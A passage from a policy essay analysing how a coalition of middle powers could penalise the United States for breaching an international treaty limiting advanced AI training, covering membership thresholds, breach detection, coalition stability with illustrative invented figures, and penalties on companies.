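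If an outside country crossed the first line, all members would tighten their export controls on the same day. If it continued, they would impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. In an extreme case, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence. Acting together is meant to make the penalties predictable and keep the penalized country from singling out one member for retaliation.

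The coalition could impose these penalties even if the United States had never signed an agreement, so they would still be available if Washington withdrew lawfully. But countermeasures would be hard to justify against a country that had broken no obligation. Members would have to rely on the WTO security exception and on restrictions that break no rule.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population, so the first countries to sign would not have to confront a superpower alone. The table compares an obvious group of US allies with these thresholds, using rounded 2025 estimates from the International Monetary Fund and the UN, and the EU's own population figure.

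| | GDP, US$ trillion | Population, millions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 21.1 | 452 |
| United Kingdom | 4.0 | 70 |
| Japan | 4.3 | 123 |
| Canada | 2.3 | 41 |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 52 |
| Total | 33.6 | 738 |
| World | 117 | 8,230 |
| Group's share | 29% | 9% |
| Needed for 20% | 23.4 | 1,646 |

The group easily passes the economic test but has less than half the people it needs, with a shortfall of about 908 million. India, with roughly 1.46 billion people, could close the gap alone and would bring the total to about 27% of the world's population. Without India, China or the United States, the group would need at least four more countries. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil would be enough, with about 990 million people between them.

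India could therefore demand large concessions for joining. It already risks US tariffs over its purchases of Russian oil, and it would want to know what it would get in return for giving up some of its own AI development. The other four have less in common with one another and with Europe, so persuading all of them would take longer.

Meeting both thresholds would not guarantee much leverage over American AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but has only about 23 million people, so it hardly affects the totals. It also has no seat at the UN, though Scher and colleagues point out that it accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and could accept AI inspections the same way. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) argues that governments should judge influence by who controls which part of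 the supply chain rather than by economic size. By that standard, a small coalition of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have more leverage than a much larger one without them.

### Detecting a breach and agreeing on it

A secret project would be harder to prove than an open withdrawal, which would be obvious. Satellites and suppliers' records can help to reveal a large data centre, because it needs thousands of expensive chips and a lot of power. At full speed, 16 H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and nearly two years to reach the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup>. Small hidden clusters would therefore be a slow way to cheat, unless someone linked many of them together.

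Better training methods would make this kind of monitoring less useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for a little over four years, a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations could match one that needs 10<sup>24</sup> today. The draft therefore also restricts research, which is harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and they suggest interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. They accept that a few people with ordinary computers might still escape notice.

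The coalition would then have to agree on what the evidence meant. Britain and Canada get much of their intelligence from the United States, which they could hardly rely on to expose an American project. Washington could also say that a disputed model was a safety test, or refuse access on grounds of military secrecy. A numerical limit would leave less to argue about than a ban on "superintelligence", which Trump and Xi left undefined in Shenzhen.

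### Whether members would stay

Once the coalition imposed penalties, Washington could offer each member separate terms. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney has warned that when countries negotiate alone with a dominant power, "we compete with each other to be the most accommodating", according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. The Greenland dispute showed that governments with different interests can quickly disagree about escalation, even when they all reject the US demand.

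A government has a reason to stay if

p × L + D > (1 − s) × R + G

Here L is the loss a member fears if the American project succeeds, and p is how much its membership lowers the chance of that success. D is the penalty the other members would impose on it for leaving. On the other side, R is the cost of US retaliation, s is the share of that cost the coalition repays, and G is whatever Washington offers the member to leave.

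All the figures in the table are invented. US retaliation would cost the member €30 billion, and Washington offers it a trade exemption worth €5 billion.

| € billion unless stated | Half of losses repaid | Three-quarters repaid | Three-quarters repaid, after a large member leaves | The same, with a greater fear of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feared loss (L) | 500 | 500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Effect of membership (p) | 2 points | 2 points | 1 point | 1 point |
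| Expected loss avoided (p × L) | 10 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Penalty for leaving (D) | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasons to stay | 15 | 15 | 8 | 53 |
| Unpaid cost of retaliation | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| US offer (G) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reasons to leave | 20 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Decision | Leave | Stay | Leave | Stay |

More generous compensation keeps the member in the coalition, but it still leaves once a large partner has left, because its own contribution achieves less and the remaining members can do less to punish it. Washington might therefore need to win over only one or two important governments. Germany or Japan would be an obvious target, and losing either would also leave less money to compensate the other members.

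One author of the middle-powers proposal has acknowledged this weakness and accepted that the first version did not address it. The author suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but thought that governments would ultimately need to be deeply convinced of the danger. In the table, greater fear of AI strengthens the coalition much more than compensation does. Heavy exit penalties may also deter governments from joining if they foresee punishment from both sides.

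The reply also depends on newly elected governments sharing their predecessors' fear. A new government that thought the danger exaggerated would put its feared loss closer to the table's €500 billion than to its €5,000 billion, and might leave the coalition within weeks of taking office.

### Acting in time and outweighing the prize

Penalties matter only if they hurt the United States before it finishes the AI work that breaks the agreement. A coalition might choose the fastest measures, such as limits on Korean memory chips, but these tend to involve the members with the most to fear from the United States.

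Suppose the United States expects to finish a forbidden system in two years, and penalties would cost it $300 billion a year, about what American companies earn from selling services to the EU. Penalties that begin to hurt after six months would cost $450 billion before the system is finished. That total falls to $150 billion if the coalition spends the first 18 months arguing about the evidence.

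Washington would compare this with what it could gain by breaking the agreement. If it saw a 10% chance of gaining $30 trillion, roughly one year of US economic output, the expected gain would be $3 trillion. A coalition that acted after six months would have to cost the United States $2 trillion a year to match that expected gain. Some forecasts of the gain are much larger. Forethought, a research organisation, considers a future in which the United States produces 99% of world GDP. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier work by the team that wrote the middle-powers proposal, argues that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. If so, Washington could regard even severe penalties as temporary.

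This comparison leaves out the danger to Americans. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race would make war between great powers and loss of control over AI more likely, and would undermine liberal democracy. They call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both hold back but may race if it doubts the other will. If Washington also saw a 10% chance of a disaster costing $30 trillion, its expected gain would disappear, and a modest penalty could be enough to change its decision. But a government that believed this might keep the agreement without any penalty if it trusted China to comply, so better inspections might do more than heavier sanctions.

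Penalties would therefore have the best chance of working while American leaders were still divided. They could strengthen officials and companies that opposed the project, as foreign tariffs did in earlier trade disputes. But they could also backfire. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht sees no way that the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy, partly because defiance would be an easy political win at home. Leicht also says the middle-powers proposal would require, among other things, threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure.

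This objection is weaker if the United States has already accepted the limits. Foreign governments would be asking it to keep its own promise, and the senators who approved the treaty could make that argument. But a president who left the treaty would presumably call it a threat to American security, and many voters would resent foreign penalties even if their country had signed the treaty.

### Bargaining for a share instead

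Forethought gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice. It expects the United States to need their help against China, and advises them to trade that help for guaranteed access to the best AI. They could host American data centres, invest in AI companies and support US foreign policy. If Washington refused them access, they could threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Later they could demand that US data centres have kill switches and that AI systems be designed to refuse orders to crush other countries.

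Guaranteeing allies access to AI would require less of Washington than a halt would, and AI companies would gain customers. It would also suit governments that doubt that superintelligence is dangerous or think nobody can prevent it. But the access may not last, as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed. The threat to sell to China also depends on allies' control over their own exports, which the MATCH Act would reduce.

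A country that followed this advice would find it harder to penalize the United States later. It would have more American data centres, more money invested in American companies and more services that Washington could withdraw, all of which raise R in the inequality. Kill switches would make it easier to penalize the United States, but a government that expected to dominate the world would have good reason to refuse them.

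Some countries are trying to depend less on the United States and China. Liu's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Chatham House, 2026) argues for "sovereign AI", meaning strategies that let a country influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests. Liu thinks complete self-reliance is impossible and recommends small groups of countries with complementary strengths. Domestic models would make a US cutoff less painful, so they could help a country bargain or join in penalties. But they would also give the country an industry with its own reasons to oppose a halt.

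### Smaller penalties and penalties on companies

A coalition could start with steps that need no proof of a breach. Governments may end research partnerships, stop sharing data or leave a group such as Pax Silica whenever they like, unless they have promised otherwise. These steps are quick and easy, and would show that breaking the agreement had consequences. But they would do Washington little harm, and some would make everyone less safe, such as closing a channel for reporting AI accidents during a dispute about dangerous AI.

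Public authorities could also stop buying AI services from any developer that broke the limits. This would directly reduce the developer's sales without restricting private customers. Trade agreements open many government contracts to American bidders but usually have security exceptions. Replacing software in hospitals and ministries would take time, so a ban on new contracts would be more realistic than immediately ending existing ones.

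The coalition could do more damage with a wider market rule that required every developer, domestic or foreign, to show that it had trained its models within the agreed limits before selling them. This would resemble a product-safety rule, and no government would have to declare the United States in breach. It would be fairer than a tariff on motorcycles or whiskey, because the burden would fall on the companies doing the forbidden work. Users might also lose the best models while their competitors elsewhere kept them.

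Suppose an American developer has annual revenue of $60 billion, including $20 billion from coalition countries (both figures are invented). The EU's AI Act already allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue on companies that supply general-purpose models, so this developer could be fined up to $1.8 billion. Losing the coalition market would cost the developer about 11 times that amount every year. The fine applies only to breaches of the Act, so the EU would need another law to enforce a treaty limit.

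If the US government merely tolerated the forbidden training, the developer would be free to stop, and might do so to avoid losing a third of its revenue. If the government ordered the training to continue, the developer would face the German pump manufacturer's problem in reverse. It earns $40 billion in the United States and depends on American chips, power and permits, so it would probably obey its own government. Congress could even pass its own blocking law against the coalition's rule.

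Europeans would also have to explain why they could punish an American company for work done in America when they object to US rules on ASML. They could argue that the United States had accepted the treaty and that the company wanted to sell the resulting model in Europe. Both arguments are reasonable, but the first fails if the United States never joined the treaty or has lawfully withdrawn, and the second does not apply to a model that the company uses only internally.

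Penalties on companies would be least useful against a project run by the US government, because a military laboratory has no European customers to lose. The coalition could still target the laboratory's suppliers, but a company with a large federal contract and Washington's protection would have much less to fear than one selling chatbots to the public.
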